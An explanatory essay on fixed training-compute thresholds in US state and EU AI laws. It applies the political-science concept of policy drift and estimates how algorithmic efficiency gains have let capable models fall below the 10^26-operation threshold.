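# Policy drift and fixed compute thresholds in AI law

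## What is a training-compute threshold, and which AI laws use one?

A training-compute threshold is a legal cut-off based on how much calculation was used to train an AI model. A law's duties apply to models above the cut-off, or to the companies that trained them, and mostly do not apply below it. California, New York and Illinois have all set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), while the European Union has set a lower one of 10^25.

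These numbers stay the same in the text of the laws while the methods and hardware for training AI models keep changing. Political scientists use the term "policy drift" for when a rule's effects change because circumstances have changed and nobody has updated its wording. To judge whether this is happening to compute thresholds, readers need to know what the number measures and what a developer must do after exceeding it.

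### What the number counts

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a huge collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, the developer repeatedly runs data through the model, adjusting the parameters each time to improve its predictions. For a language model, the data is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in this process. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers that may have a fractional part.

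A FLOP count is a total number of operations, whereas chip makers advertise speed in FLOP per second. People often confuse the two. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of the state laws, mistakenly gives the thresholds' unit as operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, performing 10^26 operations in a year would take about 10,000 such chips, and in practice more, since chips rarely run at their peak.

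Nobody has to count the operations one by one. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rule, describes two ways of estimating the total in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A developer can start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. Or it can start from the model. For large language models of the standard design, the Commission gives this approximation:

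C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. The shortcut assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those P counts only the parameters used for each token.

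Now take a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

That is 4% short of 10^26, so the model falls outside all three state laws. But after the main run, known as pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the model on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If this later work adds 10%, or 9.6 × 10^24 operations, the total comes to about 1.06 × 10^26 and the model is over the threshold. The later work counts because the definition in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to the original run. The New York and Illinois laws have the same wording.

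Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, had recommended counting pre-training only. They argued that the research linking compute to performance was about pre-training. Fine-tuning usually came to about 1% of the pre-training total, and to about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model so many times that measuring again each time would be impractical. Yet Heim and Koessler also report estimates that post-training work can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The states' broader count barely reflects that gain, because the work involves few operations. It does stop developers from leaving a large part of the training uncounted by moving it to the later stages.

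Some computation is not counted. Distillation is the training of one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a more capable one, so that the smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used for the larger model does not count towards the smaller one's total. The thresholds also exclude inference compute, which is the computation a finished model uses when people run it. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but the total over hundreds of millions of users can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude.

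The European Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material produced by a model, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 goes into the total. Failed experiments and safety tests do not count. The Commission also allows an error of 30% either way, so a developer that reported 9.6 × 10^25 operations might have used anything from about 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. SB 53 specifies neither an estimation method nor a margin of error, so a developer close to California's threshold has to judge for itself which side it is on.

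### Why lawmakers chose compute

Legislators want to single out the models that could do great damage, but nobody can observe how dangerous a model is before it exists. They use compute as a proxy because of patterns that researchers call scaling laws. As developers increase training compute, along with the number of parameters and the amount of data, the model's prediction error falls smoothly. Practical abilities improve less evenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Even so, among models built with similar methods, those trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

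Compute thresholds are also practical. Developers plan large training runs and reserve the chips in advance, so they know roughly how much compute they will use before they begin. EU law depends on this, because a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be well before training ends. Outsiders can also check the figure afterwards. Companies that rent out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without learning how the customer's model works.

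Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities, individual researchers and most start-ups without the law having to name them. The California legislature's findings in SB 53 include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The act also requires the yearly review of its definitions to consider how easily coverage can be determined early and verified by outsiders.

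Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. This holds for a given state of the art but less well over time, as they acknowledge, because algorithmic progress (better methods or data) lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute.

Other measures are closer to what legislators care about, but they become available later. Testing for dangerous capabilities requires a model to test, and nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release. A law meant to apply while a model is still in training therefore cannot depend on either.

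Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for a model's capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They defend it only as an initial filter, an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They argue that a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to tell the regulator about it and examine its risks. The results should then determine which safeguards the developer must keep in place, and precautions that turn out to be unnecessary should lapse.

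A compute threshold can miss models the law was meant to reach (under-coverage) or catch models it was not meant to reach (over-coverage). Heim and Koessler expected some of both, since nobody knew how much risk came with a given amount of compute. In response to the researcher Sara Hooker's 2024 warning that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete, they argued that regulators should update the numbers and add other measures as the technology changed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise recommends a threshold only with a mechanism for updating it.

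### Where 10^26 came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations dates from 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Companies developing a model trained with more computation than this had to notify the federal government, share the results of red-teaming (having testers try to make the model do harmful things), and report how they were protecting the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. This was the first compute threshold in force anywhere. The requirement was aimed at future models, and as far as anyone outside the companies knew, no model then on the market had crossed the threshold.

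Those were not far off. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. The American threshold is ten times the European one, and at that rate training compute grows tenfold in about 20 months.

President Trump revoked Biden's order when he took office in January 2025, but state legislators had already taken up the idea of a compute threshold. California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a stricter bill with its own threshold, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and signed Wiener's lighter SB 53 a year later. CSIS traces the high thresholds in the American bills to Biden's order.

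New York adopted the same definition by amending its law. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and whose compute had cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them if, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, their own compute had cost more than $5 million. An amendment in March 2026 removed the cost test and the distillation clause, leaving only the operation count. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the remaining wording as nearly identical to California's. The change makes the law simpler for developers, but it also means that the law no longer covers a small model with much of a large model's ability if its own training stayed below the threshold.

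Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. That month, law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* put the number of models above 10^26 at only a handful.

### The rules as they stand

Three states had enacted such laws by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The states' start dates in the table come from the law firm DLA Piper (2026), and the later dates for Illinois come from its statute.

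| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | 1 January 2026 | Transparency report with each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days. Large developers: publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Same | 1 January 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers: also file a disclosure statement and share the cost of oversight |
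| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Same | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | As in New York. Large developers: also an independent audit every year |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | None | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |

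The three state laws follow a common template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each applies to foundation models, which have broad training data, general-purpose output and many possible uses. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer is anyone who trains one. A developer gains that status when training begins if it intends to use that much compute. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

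Most of the requirements apply to the large developers. Each must publish a framework, a document explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and abide by it. The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The model must do so in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the amended RAISE Act, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same limits, and California's limit is $1 million per violation.

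In all three states, these fines apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that crosses the threshold of 10^26 operations still has to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but it does not face the same fines if it fails to do so. Whatever its revenue, a company has no obligations under these laws unless it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold.

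The number is less decisive in the EU. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm that the most advanced general-purpose models could cause. Its developer can try to rebut the presumption with evidence, such as test scores, that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable. The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise as models improve, whether or not the number changes.

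The American statutes have neither of these provisions. In California, New York and Illinois, the number is part of the definition of a frontier model, so the laws cover a model trained with 1.06 × 10^26 operations but not one trained with 9.6 × 10^25, regardless of how capable or harmless either model is. Changing this requires changing the number, and the laws differ on who may do so.

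## What is policy drift, and how can it be recognised?

The idea of policy drift comes from research on the American welfare state. The political scientist Jacob Hacker saw that the big US social programmes had come through the 1980s and 1990s largely intact but covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), he used "drift" to mean changes in a policy's operation or effects that happen without significant changes in its structure.

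### Social programmes that stood still

At the time, most scholars of the welfare state thought that conservatives had tried to cut it back and had largely failed. The standard explanation, given by the political scientist Paul Pierson in 1994, was that cuts impose heavy losses on a particular group in return for small gains spread over everyone else, and that popular programmes have constituencies ready to defend them. Hacker agreed that most programmes had resisted deep cuts, but he criticised his colleagues for looking for change only in the rules. He thought they should also have asked how many of people's risks the rules still covered.

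Governments had built these programmes for families whose risks came almost entirely from a male breadwinner's job. From the 1970s, the earnings of less skilled men fell, part-time and temporary work spread, divorce rates rose and many more women took paid work. Even a steady full-time job no longer guaranteed a family's security. Protection could therefore shrink without Congress cutting the programmes.

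Hacker's textbook case is a clause in the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, a law mainly about pensions. The clause exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Almost nobody noticed it, because insurers ran most health plans at the time and pooled the medical risks of many firms. Companies then rushed to finance their own plans, which let them escape state rules and stop sharing risks with other firms. As the number of uninsured Americans rose and states tried to extend coverage, the clause kept getting in the way. To keep the exemption, employers only had to stop Congress from revising the law, and Hacker judges that they managed this fairly easily.

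The companies in that case reorganised themselves around the rule, and this was part of the change in circumstances. So the "circumstances" in a case of drift can include how people react to the rule that governs them.

A programme also becomes harder to defend politically as it fits society's needs less and less well, according to Farrell (2005) in *Layering and Drift*, a blog post about a book chapter in which Hacker developed the argument.

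### Drift beside layering, conversion and repeal

Hacker's chapter appeared in a collection on institutional change in rich democracies. Its editors, Streeck and Thelen (2005), complained in *Introduction* that scholars tended either to understate how much was changing or to treat every change as a minor adjustment that kept the old system going. Thelen (2009), in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, reprints their grid, which sorts change by pace (gradual or abrupt) and result (continuity or a break with the past). Existing theories dealt well with abrupt breaks, such as the collapse of political institutions in the Soviet Union, and with gradual adjustments that preserved continuity. They had little to offer on gradual change that ends in a break, and drift is one way this happens.

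Other ways for policy to change include layering, which adds new rules beside the old ones, and conversion, which puts old rules to new uses. The examples below come from *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015), *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen) and Hacker's own work.

| Kind of change | What happens to the old rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal or replacement | It goes | Congress's 1996 overhaul of cash welfare for poor families |
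| Layering | It stays, with new rules beside it | Tax breaks for private retirement accounts, which compete with public pensions |
| Conversion | It stays, but people put it to a new use | The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, a law against business trusts that corporations persuaded federal courts to apply to labour unions |
| Drift | It stays and keeps its meaning, but its effects change | Seats in Japan's parliament, which the ruling party neglected to reassign as people moved to the cities |

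Repealing a compute threshold would mean striking the 10^26 figure from the statute. Layering would keep the figure and add a separate law for, say, models with very large numbers of users. Conversion would occur if officials began counting inference compute towards the same figure without changing the wording. Drift occurs without anyone acting, when the figure and its meaning stay the same but the set of models above it changes.

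New York's amendment of March 2026, which dropped the clause on distilled models, is therefore not a case of drift, because legislators narrowed the law openly. Other cases are less clear, because officials may start to read a rule differently while the world around it changes. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, reserve "drift" for rules that stay formally fixed, but acknowledge that drift often overlaps with conversion.

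### When drift is likely

Hacker expects drift where officials cannot easily adapt a rule to new purposes and legislators cannot easily rewrite it. Officials are constrained when the rule leaves them little discretion or has strong defenders, and legislators are constrained when the political system favours the status quo. He expects conversion where officials have discretion but legislators cannot easily rewrite the rule, and layering where legislators can pass new laws but the old rule is hard to adapt.

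Mahoney and Thelen, who adapted this scheme, also expect drift where opponents have strong powers to block change. But they associate it with rules that leave a lot of discretion, and they expect layering where discretion is low. For a bare number, Hacker's version seems the better guide. No official can interpret 10^26 as 10^25, so people who cannot get the number changed must live with its effects, add another rule alongside it, or do both.

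Hacker and colleagues suggest looking at how much a rule's effects change with circumstances, whether its design prompts anyone to update it, and how easily opponents can block an update. Galvin and Hacker add political polarisation, which makes it harder to agree on any new law. In the American political system, an update must pass through many stages, and an opponent can stop it at any of them.

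Blocking an update also attracts less attention than repealing a law. Politicians leave a record when they vote to abolish a popular protection, but often not when they let a bill die in committee. According to Galvin and Hacker, voters rarely demand action, because someone first has to persuade them that things would have turned out better if the legislature had acted. Lawmakers know this, so they try hard to include automatic updates, such as inflation indexing, in the laws they pass.

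Drift changes the politics around a rule. The original supporters now have to win a new law, while their opponents don't have to act. Galvin and Hacker traced this over several decades in four areas of US policy. Drift mostly reduced what the policy did in labour law and health care, but expanded it in welfare and disability insurance. In all four areas, groups that lost out tried to work around the fixed rule, often through the states, the courts or government agencies, and new groups formed in response to the problems it created. The old rule was still in force and limited what the workarounds could achieve. Congress eventually passed major reforms in health care and welfare, but not in labour law or disability insurance.

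Galvin and Hacker chose large, well-documented cases, so their evidence shows more about how such reactions unfold than about how often drift provokes them. They also looked briefly at a milder case, the effects of housing policy on women, and found weaker versions of the same reactions. They warn that drift is usually slow and that people may recognise it only when it is well advanced. By then, those who benefit may be powerful enough to keep it going.

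### Two numbers that Congress left unindexed

The federal minimum wage is the standard example. *Drift and conversion* uses it, and *The Gradual Effects of Statutory Interpretation*, a paper on drift and the US Supreme Court, calls it a classic. Congress last raised the wage in a 2007 law, which brought it to $7.25 an hour in July 2009 and made no provision for inflation. At the end of 2025 the rate was still $7.25, although consumer prices had risen by about half. An hour's work at the minimum therefore bought roughly what $4.80 had bought in 2009:

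7.25 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 4.83

The wage had lost a third of its value without any member of Congress having to vote for a cut. Members knew about the decline. In 2021, for example, the Senate voted 58 to 42 against raising the minimum to $15. About 30 states have set higher minimums, the kind of workaround that Galvin and Hacker describe, but these help only workers in those states.

The alternative minimum tax drifted in the opposite direction. Congress created the first version in 1969, after the Treasury Secretary reported that 155 people with incomes above $200,000 had paid no federal income tax. Under the later version, taxpayers calculate their tax once under the ordinary rules and once under rules that allow fewer deductions but include a large exemption, then pay the higher amount.

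From the mid-1980s, Congress adjusted the ordinary tax brackets for inflation every year but left the alternative exemption as a fixed sum. For married couples, it stayed at $45,000 from 1993 to 2000. A couple whose pay only kept up with prices owed about the same share of their income each year under the ordinary rules, but a growing share under the alternative rules. After enough years, they could owe more under the alternative rules than under the ordinary ones.

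About 600,000 taxpayers owed the tax in 1997 and about 4 million in 2011, even though Congress had been raising the exemption since 2001, usually for a year or two at a time. Without another increase, about 30 million would have owed it for 2012. Hardly anyone in Congress wanted that, but official budget forecasts already assumed the extra revenue, so a permanent fix looked expensive. In January 2013 Congress set the exemption for couples at $78,750 and indexed it to inflation. A 2017 law raised it much further, and the number of taxpayers fell to about 200,000. The exemption for couples in 2026 is $140,200.

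Inflation caused only part of this growth. The tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 lowered what people owed under the ordinary rules without a matching cut in the alternative tax, so many more people had to pay the alternative tax. That part of the increase doesn't count as drift because new legislation caused it.

A fixed number can therefore come to do too little or too much, depending on what it controls. A compute threshold could do both at once, if better methods allowed models with dangerous abilities to be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations while cheaper computing took ordinary models above that number. It could also go out of date much faster than a minimum wage. The minimum wage took about 16 years to lose a third of its value, whereas Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold every year.

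### Does somebody have to block the update?

Scholars disagree about whether drift must be deliberate. Hacker accepted in 2004 that it could be wholly inadvertent, though he thought much of it came from deliberate efforts to stop programmes from adapting. In 2015 he, Pierson and Thelen made intent part of the definition, limiting drift to rules that somebody has "deliberately held in place" as circumstances change. Galvin and Hacker (2019) repeated this wording in a draft of their article but dropped it before publication. Their final definition requires only that a policy is not updated and that its outcomes change as a result, and they add that drift "does not require active blocking."

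The case for requiring intent is that every law ages, so the term explains very little if it covers any mismatch between an old rule and new circumstances. Such a broad definition also obscures Hacker's original concern, that organised interests could win without passing legislation. Farrell quotes Hacker's conclusion that conservatives "have not had to enact major policy reforms" to move towards much of what they wanted.

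On the other side, a worker on $7.25 an hour is no better off if Congress forgot to raise the minimum wage than if lobbyists killed a bill to raise it. Legislatures also neglect rules for ordinary reasons. Supporters of a change may lack the votes, or other bills may come first. Galvin and Hacker describe the result as deferred maintenance. People who block updates also often prefer to stay out of sight, so a definition of drift that required proof of blocking would miss some of their most successful efforts.

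A workable middle course is to ask whether legislators knew that a rule's effects had shifted. Hearings, official reports and failed bills can show what they knew, whereas their motives are much harder to establish. This standard excludes laws that everyone has forgotten, but it still includes cases where the legislature knew of the shift but had other priorities.

### Drift from what?

Anyone who says that a policy has drifted also has to say what it was supposed to do. When Farrell wrote that ordinary people now bore a "massively increased burden of risk", one reader asked in a reply what the comparison was. The reader pointed out that old people had once been the poorest group in society and no longer were.

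Hacker argues that a welfare state consists of aims as well as the means for achieving them, and that scholars should judge its development against both. He also warns against assuming that a welfare state ought to adjust to every new risk. His approach works well where a law's purpose is on record and fairly specific. For example, Congress aimed the alternative minimum tax at rich people who paid no income tax, but the tax eventually reached couples with several children in high-tax states, which few people would say was the original plan.

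The minimum wage is a harder case. When Congress created it in the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, it referred to the "minimum standard of living necessary for health, efficiency, and general well-being" of workers, but attached no dollar figure to that standard. The size of the loss also depends on the starting year. The minimum wage has lost about half its value since 1968, when it was worth nearly $15 in 2025 prices, but only a third since 2009. Some of those who voted for $7.25 may also have preferred not to index it, so that Congress would have to approve each increase. To them, the loss of value since 2009 would be an accepted consequence of that choice.

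### A four-part test

Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, objected that research on drift, layering and conversion had produced no clear indicators for telling them apart. For a number in a statute, four conditions cover most of what the scholars of drift care about:

1. The rule is unchanged. Nobody has amended the number, and officials still read it in the same way.
2. Conditions have changed, and the change affects what the rule does.
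3. The rule's effects depart from its stated purpose.
4. Those able to update the rule knew this and did not act.

Much of the argument over AI thresholds will be about their purpose. California's SB 53 states one in its review clause, under which the definition of a frontier model should reach foundation models "at the frontier" of AI development. If that means the most capable models of the day, the threshold fails when a leading model stays below it, or when many models far behind the leaders cross it. But the act is also about catastrophic risk, and a model well behind the leaders could still help somebody make a biological weapon. The legislature also wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. When models like that cross the threshold, someone who cares most about sparing those companies may think the law covers too much, while someone worried about weapons may think it is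 working properly.

It also takes time to show that legislators knew about a problem and failed to act on it, and SB 53 has been in force only since 1 January 2026. The threshold of 10^26 operations is older than the law. A year before California enacted SB 53, Hooker warned that such thresholds could become obsolete, so legislators could have known about the general risk when they voted. Whether the law has since begun to miss its target depends on what developers can now build with fewer than 10^26 operations.

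## How much capability now fits below 10^26 operations?

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that these included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. The Chinese newswire Cailian Press (财联社) reported the statement the next day in *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026).

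Companies seldom publish such figures. Before this one, people mostly had to use the rate at which training methods improve to estimate how capable a model trained with 10^26 operations could be. Those estimates still matter because they apply beyond Anthropic and give some idea of how fast the threshold is becoming outdated.

### Estimating progress from past models

If a developer matches last year's model with half as many operations, its methods are twice as efficient. Researchers rarely find such neat pairs, so they usually fit an equation to data on many models' performance, compute and release dates. They attribute any improvement that compute doesn't explain to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth in output left over after they have counted the inputs. Researchers often express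 the result as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by half.

Much of the later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The team, most of them at the research organisation Epoch AI, collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, about 231 of which came with enough information to use. They judged each model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen, here Wikipedia articles and an older standard collection called the Penn Treebank. Their starting point was a known scaling law:

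L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and P and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. E is the error that no model could remove, and the remaining letters are constants. Ho and colleagues added the date by letting the effective values of P and D grow at a steady annual rate. In their equation, a 2020 model has the same loss as a 2015 model with larger P and D.

The halving time follows from those two growth rates. In a hypothetical case where effective data doubles every 12 months and effective parameters double every 24, data grows fourfold in two years and parameters twofold. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so these gains are equivalent to having eight times as much compute. That is three doublings in 24 months, which gives a halving time of eight months.

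The real data gave 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. The team tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best gave a similar central figure of 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6.

Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the rate implies that developers needed about 22,000 times less compute for the same performance. Ho and colleagues had not seen a gain anywhere near that size in their data, and they warned that the number was not good evidence that modern methods could make an extremely small model perform like a huge one. They also had trouble separating the effect of methods from that of scale, since the newer models in their data were usually bigger too. Whitfill argued in a 2025 critique that correcting for this might cut the total gain by a factor of about ten. Spread over nine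 years, that reduction would lengthen the halving time only from about 8 months to about 10.

### Gains that depend on scale

A more serious challenge came from experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study led from MIT, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed or reversed one improvement at a time in small language models, retrained them and measured how much more compute they needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes tested cut it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

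That left most of the 22,000 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes and found that switching from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, helped more at larger scale. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, it was about 350-fold. In 2022, developers also began increasing training data in step with the number of parameters, where earlier advice had favoured adding parameters. This change, too, helped more at larger scale.

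In total, the team could account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. This is about 2.1-fold a year, so the compute needed halved about every 11 months. The two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

The team extrapolated far beyond its experiments. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the team projected the results to a 2023 compute level of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which is still nearly 8,000 times below the threshold in the state laws. The result is also sensitive to how well LSTMs scale, which few people have studied. The team relied on other researchers' estimates for some improvements, including better data, and left out reinforcement learning.

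Even so, their work raises a problem with using the historical rate to judge a threshold set in October 2023, because leading developers had already adopted both big scale-dependent changes by then and could not adopt them again. Gundlach and colleagues also show how much the choice of baseline matters, using a series of growing mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models appears to rise by about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but their gain over an ordinary Transformer is a constant factor of two, so the rate of progress on that baseline is zero.

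More recently, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations, and found that newer data had improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved about 44-fold in six years, so the compute needed for the same performance halved about every 13 months. Patel and Han scored their models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, and repeated runs because the scores were noisy. They could not include the big companies' private data and methods.

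Some gains are much smaller for small models, which matters more the further below a threshold a developer works. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers, in which the mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 at 10^20 operations but by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A developer working at 10^25 would keep most of a gain like that. Scale dependence is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a university could reproduce a frontier model on a few chips, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a large company could do so with a tenth of the original compute.

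The pattern may not be inevitable either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different methods.

### A rough formula

The halving times can be turned into an estimate of how far the threshold has aged. Imagine the best model that anyone could have trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden's order introduced the number. The compute needed to match it t months later is:

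C(t) = 10^26 × 2^(−t/d)

Here d is the halving time in months. December 2026 is 38 months after the order, which gives these results:

| Halving time | Operations needed in December 2026 | Reduction since October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3.7 × 10^24 | About 27-fold |
| 12 months | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 9-fold |
| 17 months | 2.1 × 10^25 | About 5-fold |

Eight months is close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Twelve months is between the figures implied by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han, and seventeen is near the slow end of the pooled range from 2024. The twelve-month result is close to the EU's threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic now also proposes for American law.

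The answer is less certain than the table makes it look. The 2024 estimate has a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, for which the formula gives 2.9 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^25 operations, a more than fiftyfold range. No model trained with 10^26 operations was known to exist in October 2023, so the abilities of such a model are also a projection.

The formula also ignores differences in efficiency between developers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates capability from test scores, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5. It came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Training methods in general did not improve fivefold in a month, so the gap mostly reflects differences between the two companies and how they trained their models. It is as large as the formula's slowest estimate for three years of progress.

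At the end of 2026, the assumption of a constant rate seems the weakest. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of general capability began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on its own unpublished code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

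Neither result gives a halving time directly, because OpenAI did not hold compute fixed. On the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggested that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, and that the jump came when it fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using the larger computing capacity it had built up in the meantime. On that account, part of the acceleration is delayed progress and part is more compute. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put more weight on efficiency, calling it "one very large component" of the acceleration in AI research. If so, a halving time based on the years before 2024 would be too long for 2026. OpenAI's published figures do not show which explanation is right.

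### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish's statement doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), he said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models needed and that some models had used well under 10^26 operations. He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI systems took on more of the research, even if training runs did not grow much. He acknowledged that publishing the information hurt Anthropic competitively, but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy.

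Anthropic had earlier said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a March 2025 note by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025). Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. Some probably were, but the new statement shows that the company could also advance the frontier without crossing the threshold.

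Under its review clause, California's SB 53 is meant to reach models at the frontier. On the plainest reading of that aim, the 10^26 threshold missed some of those models in 2026.

McCandlish did not list the models, so it is harder to say how many fell below the threshold. In a comment on another LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forum user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" would still be accurate if Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov thought they probably had, and that the models below the threshold included several versions of Opus, the next tier down. These are guesses, and outsiders can infer little about a model that a company keeps private. The disclosure suggests, for example, that Nesov's earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 operations for the Opus 4 series was several times too high.

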